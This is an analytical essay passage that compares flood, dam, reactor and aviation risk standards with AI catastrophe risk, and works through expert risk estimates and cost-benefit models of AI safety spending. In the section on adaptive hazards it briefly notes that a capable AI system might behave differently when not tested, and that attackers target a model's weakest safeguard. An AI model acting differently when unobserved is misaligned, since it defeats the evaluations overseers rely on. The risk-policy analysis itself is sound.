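Standards also reveal a society's current preferences only if someone keeps reconsidering them. The Dutch coastal standards barely changed for almost sixty years, although the economy had grown fivefold by the early 2000s. It is far more likely that nobody had redone the calculation than that the Dutch had chosen to keep the same standards. If the standards were right in 1958, that choice would have meant valuing everything behind the dikes, including their own lives, at a fifth of its worth. An independent review in 2004 concluded that the standards no longer properly reflected the value of what they protected, and the government replaced them in 2017.

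The river standard of 1 in 1,250 was a more recent choice, but the 1993 committee compared it only with 1 in 500. We can infer from its decision that the committee thought the extra safety was worth the extra cost and damage to the landscape. Because it never considered a stricter standard, we can't tell whether it would have found one too expensive.

A rough calculation shows how much the landscape could matter. For the Bommelerwaard, an area along the river Waal, Kind's optimal standard for 2050 is 1 in 7,500. If potential damage grows by 2 percent a year, the same method would have given about 1 in 2,400 for 1993. The committee's 1 in 1,250 would then be optimal if the harm to the landscape was valued at nearly as much as the construction cost. Someone who left out the landscape would conclude that the committee undervalued lives, when it may have valued them normally and also wanted to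 preserve old river villages.

### Written rules and unfinished repairs

A society pays for a standard only when it builds to it. Dutch law sets a 2050 deadline for reinforcing the country's dikes, but at the pace of the past ten years the work will finish around 2077. The law therefore overstates what the Dutch have been willing to pay so far.

In 2023 the Association of State Dam Safety Officials estimated that repairing American non-federal dams would cost $157.5 billion, including about $34 billion for the high-hazard ones, or very roughly $2 million for each high-hazard dam. If that $2 million cut one dam's annual failure probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a failure would kill 20 people, the repair would prevent 0.018 expected deaths a year. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, it would cost $3.9 million per life saved, even without deducting any avoided damage, which is little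 more than a quarter of the American VSL. Under FERC's guidance, such a repair would be easy to justify, yet many owners put off similar work for years.

An unrepaired dam gives an upper limit on what its owner was willing to pay only if the owner could have paid. Many American dams belong to small towns, farmers or homeowners' associations that can't borrow millions of dollars, so their repair backlog is better evidence of how little money they have than of how much they value a life. State and federal governments could have paid, so their reluctance is better evidence of willingness to pay.

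The rules can be less strict than they look. The Bureau of Reclamation avoids the terms "criteria" and "tolerable risk" because its estimates are only approximate. A dam with an estimated risk above 1 in 10,000 has "increasing justification" for repairs or further study. Several dams' estimated risk fell significantly when engineers looked more closely, and in 2011 the bureau dropped the category that had called for expedited action on the highest estimates.

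### Using a rejected project as well as an adopted one

The best remaining evidence comes from governments that accepted one project and refused another after seeing the costs and benefits of both. In 2012 the Dutch parliament backed stronger dikes in three regions. The least profitable projects there just earned the required return when each death prevented was valued at €7 million. The government declined a wider program that would have cost roughly €110 million per death prevented. If ministers and members of parliament understood the study, they were willing to pay at least €7 million but less than €110 million to prevent a death. The €7 million came from a survey, but the lower limit isn't entirely circular because parliament could have rejected the result. That limit is less certain because the dikes are unfinished.

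New Zealand's decisions imply a narrower range. The country still requires retrofits in Christchurch, where those required under the old law cost about NZ$13 million per life saved after deducting avoided repairs. It now exempts Auckland, where retrofits would have cost between NZ$48 million and NZ$192 million per life saved. These limits are less reliable than the Dutch ones because owners pay most of the cost and because the new law requires less work in Christchurch too. New Zealand's ordinary value of NZ$17.5 million per life lies within its range, and the €7 million value lies at the bottom of the Dutch range, so both countries' decisions can be explained without a premium for preventing deaths in disasters.

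Such a range is meaningful only if the government estimated costs and deaths before it decided, considered both stricter and looser options than the one it chose, and then completed the work. The expected deaths must also have affected the decision beyond what property and landscape would explain. The decisions of 1958, 1978 and 1993 each fail at least one of these conditions. The Dutch decision of 2012 comes closest to meeting them, and its range could be narrowed using the six areas where planners later proposed stricter standards because of group risk. Dividing the extra cost of those standards by the extra deaths they prevent would give a direct estimate of what the Dutch will pay to avoid a flood that kills many people at once.

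## What one-in-ten-thousand-year protection would imply for AI spending

A government could apply these standards to AI in two ways. It could copy the probability limit and require AI to have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Or it could copy the willingness to pay and spend as much to prevent an expected death from AI as it already spends to prevent one from a flood or a car crash. The two can lead to very different budgets, because a probability limit has to be met whatever it costs, while a price per life sets no limit on the remaining risk.

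### Published estimates of the annual risk

In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of all people within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median estimates for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the medians for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

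Other estimates concern extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports an earlier study that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a post in which Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave his estimate. The table converts each figure into the constant annual probability that would produce it.

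| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Stated probability | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% by 2050 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die | 5% by 2050 | 1 in 480 |
| Median superforecaster, earlier study | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Median AI expert, earlier study | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
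| Metaculus forecasters | Extinction or nearly | About 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | 10% in 100 years | 1 in 950 |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 95 |

Only the superforecasters' estimate of extinction meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. A few people are far more optimistic, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Growiec and Prettner list at under 0.01 percent in total. That would meet the limit even if all the risk fell in a single year. At the other extreme, Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, relays a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI sees a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years, or about 1 in 3 a year, unless governments regulate AI or developers agree to slow down.

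All of these estimates are opinions, and some are unreliable even as measures of opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The question gave no deadline, so nobody can turn the answers into an annual risk. Shulman and Thornley say that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording changed researchers' answers implausibly. Dam engineers also rely mostly on degrees of belief, but the Bureau of Reclamation could check its limit of 1 in 10,000 against a combined 10,000 years of dam operation.

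### Russell's reactor comparison

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, wants a much stricter limit. In a newspaper interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

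Those multiples imply a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 10 percent over a century. If the 10 percent risk applied to the next decade instead, as Hubinger believes, the multiples would be ten times larger.

The reactor figure is much stricter than the targets regulators use. The American benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year, is a thousand times looser, and the international recommendation for new plants is a hundred times looser. The AP1000's designers predict about 1 in 2 million, which is also less strict. The closest official match is the British lower boundary of 1 in 10 million, but it applies to accidents that would kill 100 or more people, and most meltdowns so far would not have met that threshold.

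If we start from the actual American benchmark and keep Russell's requirement that extinction be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, the limit is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would be 100 to 1,000 times too high. Every estimate in the table would still exceed the limit, but by far less than Russell claims.

His other step, however, is lenient, because extinction would kill millions of times as many people as even a very bad reactor accident. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people and the allowed probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, extinction would have to be 8 million times rarer than a meltdown, or about 1 in 80 billion a year. Russell starts from too strict a reactor standard but adjusts too little for the difference in scale, and his final figure lies between the two corrected ones.

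Aviation has a limit of one in a billion, but it applies to each hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule, which covers failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the limit comes to about 1 in 330,000 a year.

Russell gave a different justification in testimony on 2 December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. This argument doesn't depend on reactors, but it resembles the American nuclear safety goals, which cap a plant's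 risk at a small fraction of the risks its neighbors already face. The claim about what people would accept is Russell's own judgment. NDTV reports that he has also urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk themselves, one for each type of consequence.

### Stretching a dam limit to eight billion deaths

The Bureau of Reclamation's limit line keeps expected deaths at 0.001 a year for dams that could kill between ten and 1,000 people. Extending it to everyone alive gives

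0.001 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000000000125

or 1 in 8 trillion a year. The universe is only about 14 billion years old. A line that started from the same point but had the Dutch slope of two would give a limit around a billion times stricter still.

No dam agency designed its risk limit for losses on this scale. The bureau's own limit stops getting stricter at 1,000 deaths because of cost, and the New South Wales regulator distrusts any probability estimate below 1 in 100,000. Nobody could show that an AI system met a limit of 1 in 8 trillion, and the risk from asteroids alone exceeds that limit.

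Limits on individual risk are easier to apply to AI. If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so these limits apply without extrapolation.

| Rule | Limit it implies for an event that kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation's sloping line, extended | 1 in 8 trillion |
| American goal for early deaths near a reactor | 1 in 2 million |
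| Bureau of Reclamation's actual rule above 1,000 deaths | 1 in a million |
| Australian rule for existing dams | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dutch limit on individual flood risk | 1 in 100,000 |
| British limit on the risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |

Excluding the extended line, the rules differ by a factor of 200, which is modest for this subject. All of them are at least as strict as 1 in 10,000.

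Limits on individual risk also apply to a catastrophe that kills only some people. If it would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk is a tenth of the event's probability. Using the experts' figures up to 2050, that risk is 1 in 4,800 a year if AI progresses rapidly, about twice the level British regulators call intolerable. If progress is slow, it is 1 in 24,000 a year, which is within the British limit but about four times the Dutch one. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because the experts were asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

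### A $400 billion package

Governments that copied the willingness to pay would use the ordinary value of a statistical life, since there is little sign that they pay a premium to prevent disasters. Shulman and Thornley do this for catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, and get about 17 percent for the century, or 1.85 percent a decade. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

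They then propose a package of measures against all three dangers, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation counts only American lives:

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million = about 181,500 expected deaths prevented

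At $7 million per life, the low end of the official range at the time, the lives saved would be worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost of the package. The package would cost about $2.2 million per life saved, or $4.3 million if future deaths are discounted at the same rate. Both figures are far below the current American value of $14.2 million per life.

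Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. With a central value of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. Their case also gives no weight to future generations. They argue that a government that gave future generations overwhelming weight would have to impose costs that voters would reject.

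The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the crucial input and has the least support. Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment, claiming that across many worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. A reduction of about a twentieth of the risk they started with seems reasonable, but it isn't a measurement. If the true figure is below 0.06 points, the package fails on their most cautious assumptions.

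AI is also a small part of the package, at up to $10 billion of the $320 billion itemized. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The pandemic measures might pay for themselves just by making another Covid-19 less likely, and the historical record shows how often such pandemics happen. AI safety spending has no similar justification to fall back on. But $10 billion is little enough that, on the same cautious assumptions, it breaks even if it cuts the decade's chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

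### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), a draft by a Stanford economist, gives a much larger figure. Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). He also notes that in 2020 Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

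In the model, AI brings a single extinction risk of 1 percent at the end of ten years. Money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that avoidable part, spending another year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on. If G is total spending in years of GDP,

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^G

If people discount the future at 1 percent a year and care only about themselves, the draft puts the best level of spending at 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

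| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The optimal amount of spending falls if spending does little to reduce the risk, because it buys too little protection, but it also falls if spending is very effective, because less is needed. If spending is ineffective enough, the optimal amount is zero. It was zero in a third of Jones's 10 million simulations with random inputs, and the average across all of them was 8.1 percent of GDP.

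These results look too high by the draft's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The cost per life saved is about $40 million, four times the value Jones assumes.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The draft measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending against ten years' income. Putting both in the same units has the same effect as dividing the value of a life by ten. Because the model multiplies that value by the size of the risk, 15.8 percent of GDP then becomes the right answer for an extinction risk of 10 percent, not 1 percent. For a risk of 1 percent the right answer is zero, since even the first dollars would cost about $25 million per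 life. Spending starts to pay once the decade's risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. (Jones's opening calculation is unaffected, and it does support spending up to about 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years, if that removed the whole 1 percent risk.)

The effectiveness of spending matters at least as much as the size of the risk. If a year's GDP could remove 99 percent of the avoidable risk instead of half, the corrected model would justify some spending at a risk of about 0.4 percent. Jones's baseline assumes that small budgets achieve very little. By his formula, $400 billion lowers the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect their package to lower it by at least 0.1 points, twenty times as much. Neither assumption comes from data. But the cheapest and most useful measures usually come first, so a curve based on the effect of spending trillions of dollars is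 probably a poor guide to what the first $10 billion would achieve.

### The dike formula applied to AI

The formula for Dutch dikes makes it possible to work out a probability limit from the cost of safety:

optimal annual probability = r × C / (ln 10 × V)

where r is the discount rate, C the cost of cutting the probability tenfold and V the damage. Take the deaths of all 340 million Americans at $10 million each, which makes V $3.4 quadrillion, and the Dutch government's old discount rate of 5.5 percent. The table leaves out property and everyone who lives elsewhere.

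| Cost of a tenfold cut in risk | Optimal limit if everyone dies | Optimal limit if a tenth of people die |
|---|---|---|
| $14 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 140,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 1.4 million |

The Dutch standard of 1 in 10,000 would be optimal for extinction only if cutting the risk tenfold cost about half of America's annual GDP. If it costs less, the limit should be stricter. Russell's 1 in 100 million would be optimal if a tenfold cut cost about $1.4 billion.

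This is only an illustration. It assumes that the annual risk is steady and that each tenfold reduction has the same price. Dutch engineers can achieve this by adding another 76 centimeters of dike each time, but AI may offer nothing comparable, and nobody knows C even roughly.

We can instead use Eijgenraam's rule to estimate what a tenfold cut in the risk would be worth today. Under the rule, a dike project is due once it reduces expected loss in its first year by at least a year's interest on its cost. Suppose AI has a 1 in 2,400 chance each year of killing a tenth of the population, the experts' figure for slow progress. The expected American loss is about $140 billion a year. A tenfold cut would save nine-tenths of that, enough to cover the interest on $2.3 trillion. With rapid progress, the expected loss is about $710 billion a year, and the same cut would be worth nearly $12 trillion.

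### How little it takes to justify current spending

Actual budgets are far smaller. The clearest public figure that Shulman and Thornley cite is the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation granted for AI safety research in 2023, about half of what the average American reactor owner spent on improvements after Fukushima. That figure is old and covers only one agency. A full total would also include spending by charitable donors and AI companies, but it is hard to decide which company spending to count, because much of what companies do to make a model safe also makes it a better product.

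Shulman and Thornley propose spending up to $10 billion over a decade, which is at most $1 billion a year, or about 0.003 percent of American GDP. If progress is slow and the expected loss is $140 billion a year, that spending would pay for itself by removing 0.7 percent of the risk. The Dutch spend about 1 percent of GDP on flood defenses, fresh water and climate-proofing. The same share of American GDP would be about $290 billion a year, roughly twice the expected loss under slow progress, so it wouldn't pay for itself even if it removed all the risk. Under rapid progress, it would pay for itself by removing about 40 percent.

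The values usually placed on a human life easily justify spending billions of dollars a year on AI safety, if the money reduces the risk even slightly. They justify hundreds of billions only if the risk is near the high end of experts' estimates and spending can remove a large part of it.

### What AI rules require instead

AI rules rarely contain a probability limit like the ones for dikes and dams. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets how likely a given harm is allowed to be, and only this kind resembles a dike standard.

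Companies mostly use capability thresholds. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 of them promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but left themselves free to define these by capability instead of probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose "risk thresholds" depend on how much a model would help someone carry out a specific threat. At the critical level, where the model would uniquely enable the threat, the developer promises to stop development if it can't reduce the danger. The quoted passage gives no probability for the threat.

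Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds in daily decisions. Similarly, American nuclear regulators turn a goal for cancer risk, which nobody can observe, into a target for core damage.

An invented case shows the steps. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a competent group tries to cause a pandemic. Without AI it has a 2 percent chance of success, and with a new model's help it has 10 percent. The model therefore adds

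0.1 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.008

or 1 in 125 a year. If the company will accept no more than an extra 1 in 10,000, its safeguards must block the group at least 98.75 percent of the time. A model able to raise the group's chances that much has crossed the capability threshold, and the company may not release it until its safeguards are that good.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If a competitor's model already raises the group's chance to 9 percent, the new model adds only 1 in 1,000, and safeguards that work 90 percent of the time are enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many developers assess marginal risk in this way, against different baselines. Each company can then stay within its own limit while the total risk keeps rising. A Dutch dike, by contrast, has to meet its standard whatever the condition of the dikes next to it.

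The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and add that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. But capability thresholds also depend on uncertain estimates, because somebody still has to judge how dangerous a capability is. Stating the acceptable risk in advance at least makes it harder for a company to relax its standard when it wants to release a model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set that level. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes leaving it to companies more harshly, and argues that without a level of risk that society has accepted, as it has for nuclear power, developers can claim to be safe by standards nobody can verify.

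The EU has gone partway with a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the AI Act. Under the code's fourth commitment (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers specify criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the criteria must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance, but each developer chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable.

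## How AI catastrophe differs from floods, earthquakes and reactor accidents

Engineers who use the dike formula to set a standard need to know how likely a flood is, what it would destroy and what a safer dike would cost. They also assume that the sea won't react to the dike and that the country will survive to rebuild. None of this can be taken for granted with AI. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and conclude that no other sector resembles it in all its key features.

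Two of these differences, poor evidence about the risk and the unknown cost of safety, mostly make it less certain how much to spend. Attackers who adapt, the benefits of AI, and free-riding between countries favor spending less. A short period of danger and an irreparable loss favor spending more.

### Records, physics and judgment

Dutch engineers had fifty years of tide records, and seismologists can measure how fast a fault moves, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Before Teton Dam failed, the Bureau of Reclamation's record was enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, dam failure rates above about 1 in 3,400 a year. At the same confidence level, the four years since ChatGPT appeared rule out only an annual risk of AI catastrophe above about 53 percent, and they are a poor guide to the risk from more capable systems.

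The aviation limit that Koessler and colleagues cite came up at a workshop that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held at the AI Action Summit in 2025. The organizers warn in their account of the workshop to "beware the analogy" with aviation and nuclear power. Participants pointed out that the most advanced AI systems are new and constantly changing, with few past incidents to learn from. The systems are also general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Other participants objected that the nuclear industry was still new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

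Nuclear history partly supports that objection. Judging by the accidents since, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was wrong by a factor of only about three. But its analysts could count how often pumps and diesel generators failed and combine those rates.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) attempts something similar for AI and explains why the reactor method doesn't carry over directly. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and an AI system might discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. The paper compares such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

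In this method, assessors start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how each of these could lead to harm, and record the evidence and assumptions for each path. They then place each path's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but the uncertainty multiplies with each step in a path. If a path has four steps and the probability of each could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the probability of the whole path could lie anywhere in a 10,000-fold range.

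Engineers have worked with uncertainty on this scale before. They design American dams for a "maximum" storm of unknown rarity, and van Dantzig estimated a 10,000-year flood from a short record of tides. But he could at least extend a line that fitted the data, and the same physics governed the storm tides of 1888 and 1953, whereas next year's AI may work differently from this year's.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using formal methods to get estimates from experts, then updating those estimates as test results and incidents come in. It reviews five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that all five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees, such as a guarantee that a reactor will survive a specified list of faults. AI developers can't offer comparable guarantees, because a model's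 inner workings come from training and aren't designed part by part.

Engineers can also allow for poor evidence by adding a safety margin. The EU's code of practice calls for AI developers to do the same, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often leave the margin out.

None of this justifies treating the risk as zero. A budget should be based on the average of the plausible probabilities, and high estimates affect that average most. Someone who gives equal weight to the median superforecaster's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year and Evan Hubinger's estimate of 1 in 95 should plan for about 1 in 190 a year. But the result depends on whose estimates are included, and a single extreme estimate can outweigh all the others.

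Economists disagree about what to do when the probabilities themselves are in doubt. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, raises the possibility of planning for the worst plausible probability, which would justify spending more. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertain decisions. The paper describes an alternative from climate planning, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures.

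### What a safety budget buys

The Delta Committee knew roughly what it would cost to make a flood ten times less likely, but nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe. For example, developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, this may reliably prevent a model from learning some complex scientific subjects, but it doesn't work well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers can test the filtered model's knowledge, but they can't measure how much the filtering has reduced the annual risk of a catastrophe.

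A given project to reduce AI risk may not even help. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) notes that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse, and would worry about a sudden $100 billion a year in funding for that reason.

A small chance of harm can change whether a program is worth its cost. With slow AI progress, spending $1 billion a year breaks even if it removes 0.7 percent of the risk. Suppose such a program has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by 3 percent and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 3 percent, perhaps because its research also helps developers build more powerful systems. On average it removes 0.6 percent of the risk, slightly too little to break even.

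The Dutch didn't fully understand how much protection their spending bought until research showed how much seepage weakened their dikes. AI funders can similarly start with small and varied projects, measure what they can, and stop the ones that do harm. Not knowing the price of reducing AI risk is therefore a better reason to increase spending in stages than to spend nothing.

### When the hazard adapts

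A criminal or terrorist will look for an AI model's weakest safeguard, whereas the height of a flood doesn't depend on where a dike is weak. Suppose there are five ways to get dangerous help from a model, and its safeguards block four of them 99 percent of the time and the fifth 80 percent of the time. Someone who picks a method at random succeeds 4.8 percent of the time, while someone who knows the weak spot succeeds 20 percent of the time. The average failure rate from testing would understate the danger from the second person about fourfold.

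A capable AI system might also behave differently when it isn't being tested. Touzet and colleagues warn that watching a model in the laboratory is unlikely to show with certainty how it will act elsewhere. Developers may respond to safeguards too. A company with better safeguards may feel able to release a more powerful model sooner, which uses up some of the added safety. (The Dutch have done something similar by building more behind their dikes.)

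All this lowers the return on any one safeguard, because its benefit shrinks as people adapt. But computer security experts have always faced opponents who adapt, and they still find many defenses worth buying. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a method that breaks a cyberattack into steps, identifies those that cost the attacker most, and estimates how much AI lowers that cost. A safeguard that makes those steps expensive again can be worthwhile even if some attackers get through. Defenders can also adapt by fixing weaknesses as they find them.

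### The benefits of AI

The Dutch build dikes only for protection, so they give up little except money by raising them. Slowing AI could mean giving up economic growth and new medicines. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk those benefits would justify.

In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, but each year also brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. (Jones says the risk figures are made up.) An average American's year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing it therefore costs 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI when

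value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = yearly growth from AI ÷ yearly extinction risk

With these numbers the right-hand side is 10. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead, the right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is already 6, so society should never start.

How soon people should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists call risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

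In Jones's second model, AI is a single gamble, with all the risk at the start. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk at the higher levels of risk aversion, because people who are already well off gain little from more consumption. Longer lives can justify much more. The model discounts the future at 1 percent a year and starts with a mortality rate of 1 percent, so a person's future is worth about 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, years of life today. Halving mortality raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or 67 years. Even with no economic growth, someone could accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything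 in exchange for that halving, since three-quarters of 67 is 50.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't necessarily lower the acceptable risk in the model. Without medical progress, it falls toward zero because more is at stake. But if AI would double everyone's lifespan, future generations would benefit too, and in one of Jones's examples a planner who doesn't discount the future accepts up to a 50 percent risk.

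These results depend heavily on risk aversion. Lashkari points out that studies of how the value of a statistical life changes with income imply a risk aversion of only 0.3 to 0.8, below every row in the table. In the model, any risk short of certain extinction would then be worth taking in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that many economists assume risk aversion above 1.

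The model also allows only two choices, AI now or AI never. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. We can add a one-year delay to the second model, with a risk aversion of 2 and a 2 percent risk if society uses AI now. If AI only raises growth, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to below about 1.8 percent. If AI would also halve mortality, waiting a year also means more deaths, so the risk has to fall below about 1.4 percent. So a society that would accept a 29 percent risk rather than give up AI forever should still wait a year to remove a third of a 2 percent risk.

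The benefits of AI are a stronger argument against slowing it than against paying for safety. They also make survival more valuable. *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk of extinction, even if its probability were near the bottom of the experts' range. Its baseline assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, so the planner is protecting an extremely rich future. In practice, it is hard to make AI safer without slowing it because, as Lashkari notes, most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI's development.

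### Who pays and who benefits

A dike protects the country that pays for it. If AI could kill everyone, a country that reduces the risk protects the whole world, but its government may count only its own citizens' lives. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so under the dike formula, a US government that counted only their lives would accept a risk about 24 times higher than if it counted everyone equally. A Dutch government that counted only Dutch lives would accept a risk more than 400 times higher.

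Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at asteroid defense to see what countries do about such a danger. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing, which looks like free-riding, since an asteroid could hit any of them.

Chevalier also calculates how much the American program spends per life. It costs about $3 billion, and she guesses that it halves a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid will devastate the country. Over ten years, this prevents

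0.000012 × 340 million = about 4,100 expected deaths

at about $0.75 million each, far below the usual American value of a life.

That figure is fragile because it assumes that an asteroid able to destroy one city would kill every American, and that the program also halves the risk from asteroids large enough to end civilization. The asteroid NASA deflected in its 2022 test was only large enough to destroy a city. The risk to the United States from asteroids of that size is about 1 in a million a year. If the program halves only that risk, and each such asteroid would kill a million people, the program prevents five expected deaths in ten years, at $600 million each. We can therefore infer very little from asteroid spending about how much Americans value avoiding extinction.

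Free-riding does less damage to AI safety research than to restrictions on AI companies. When one country funds safety research and others use the results without paying, the world still becomes safer. But if one country restricts its AI companies, others may see a chance to overtake it and take more risks. Chevalier considers this second problem worse, especially in poorer countries, where the immediate economic benefits matter more.

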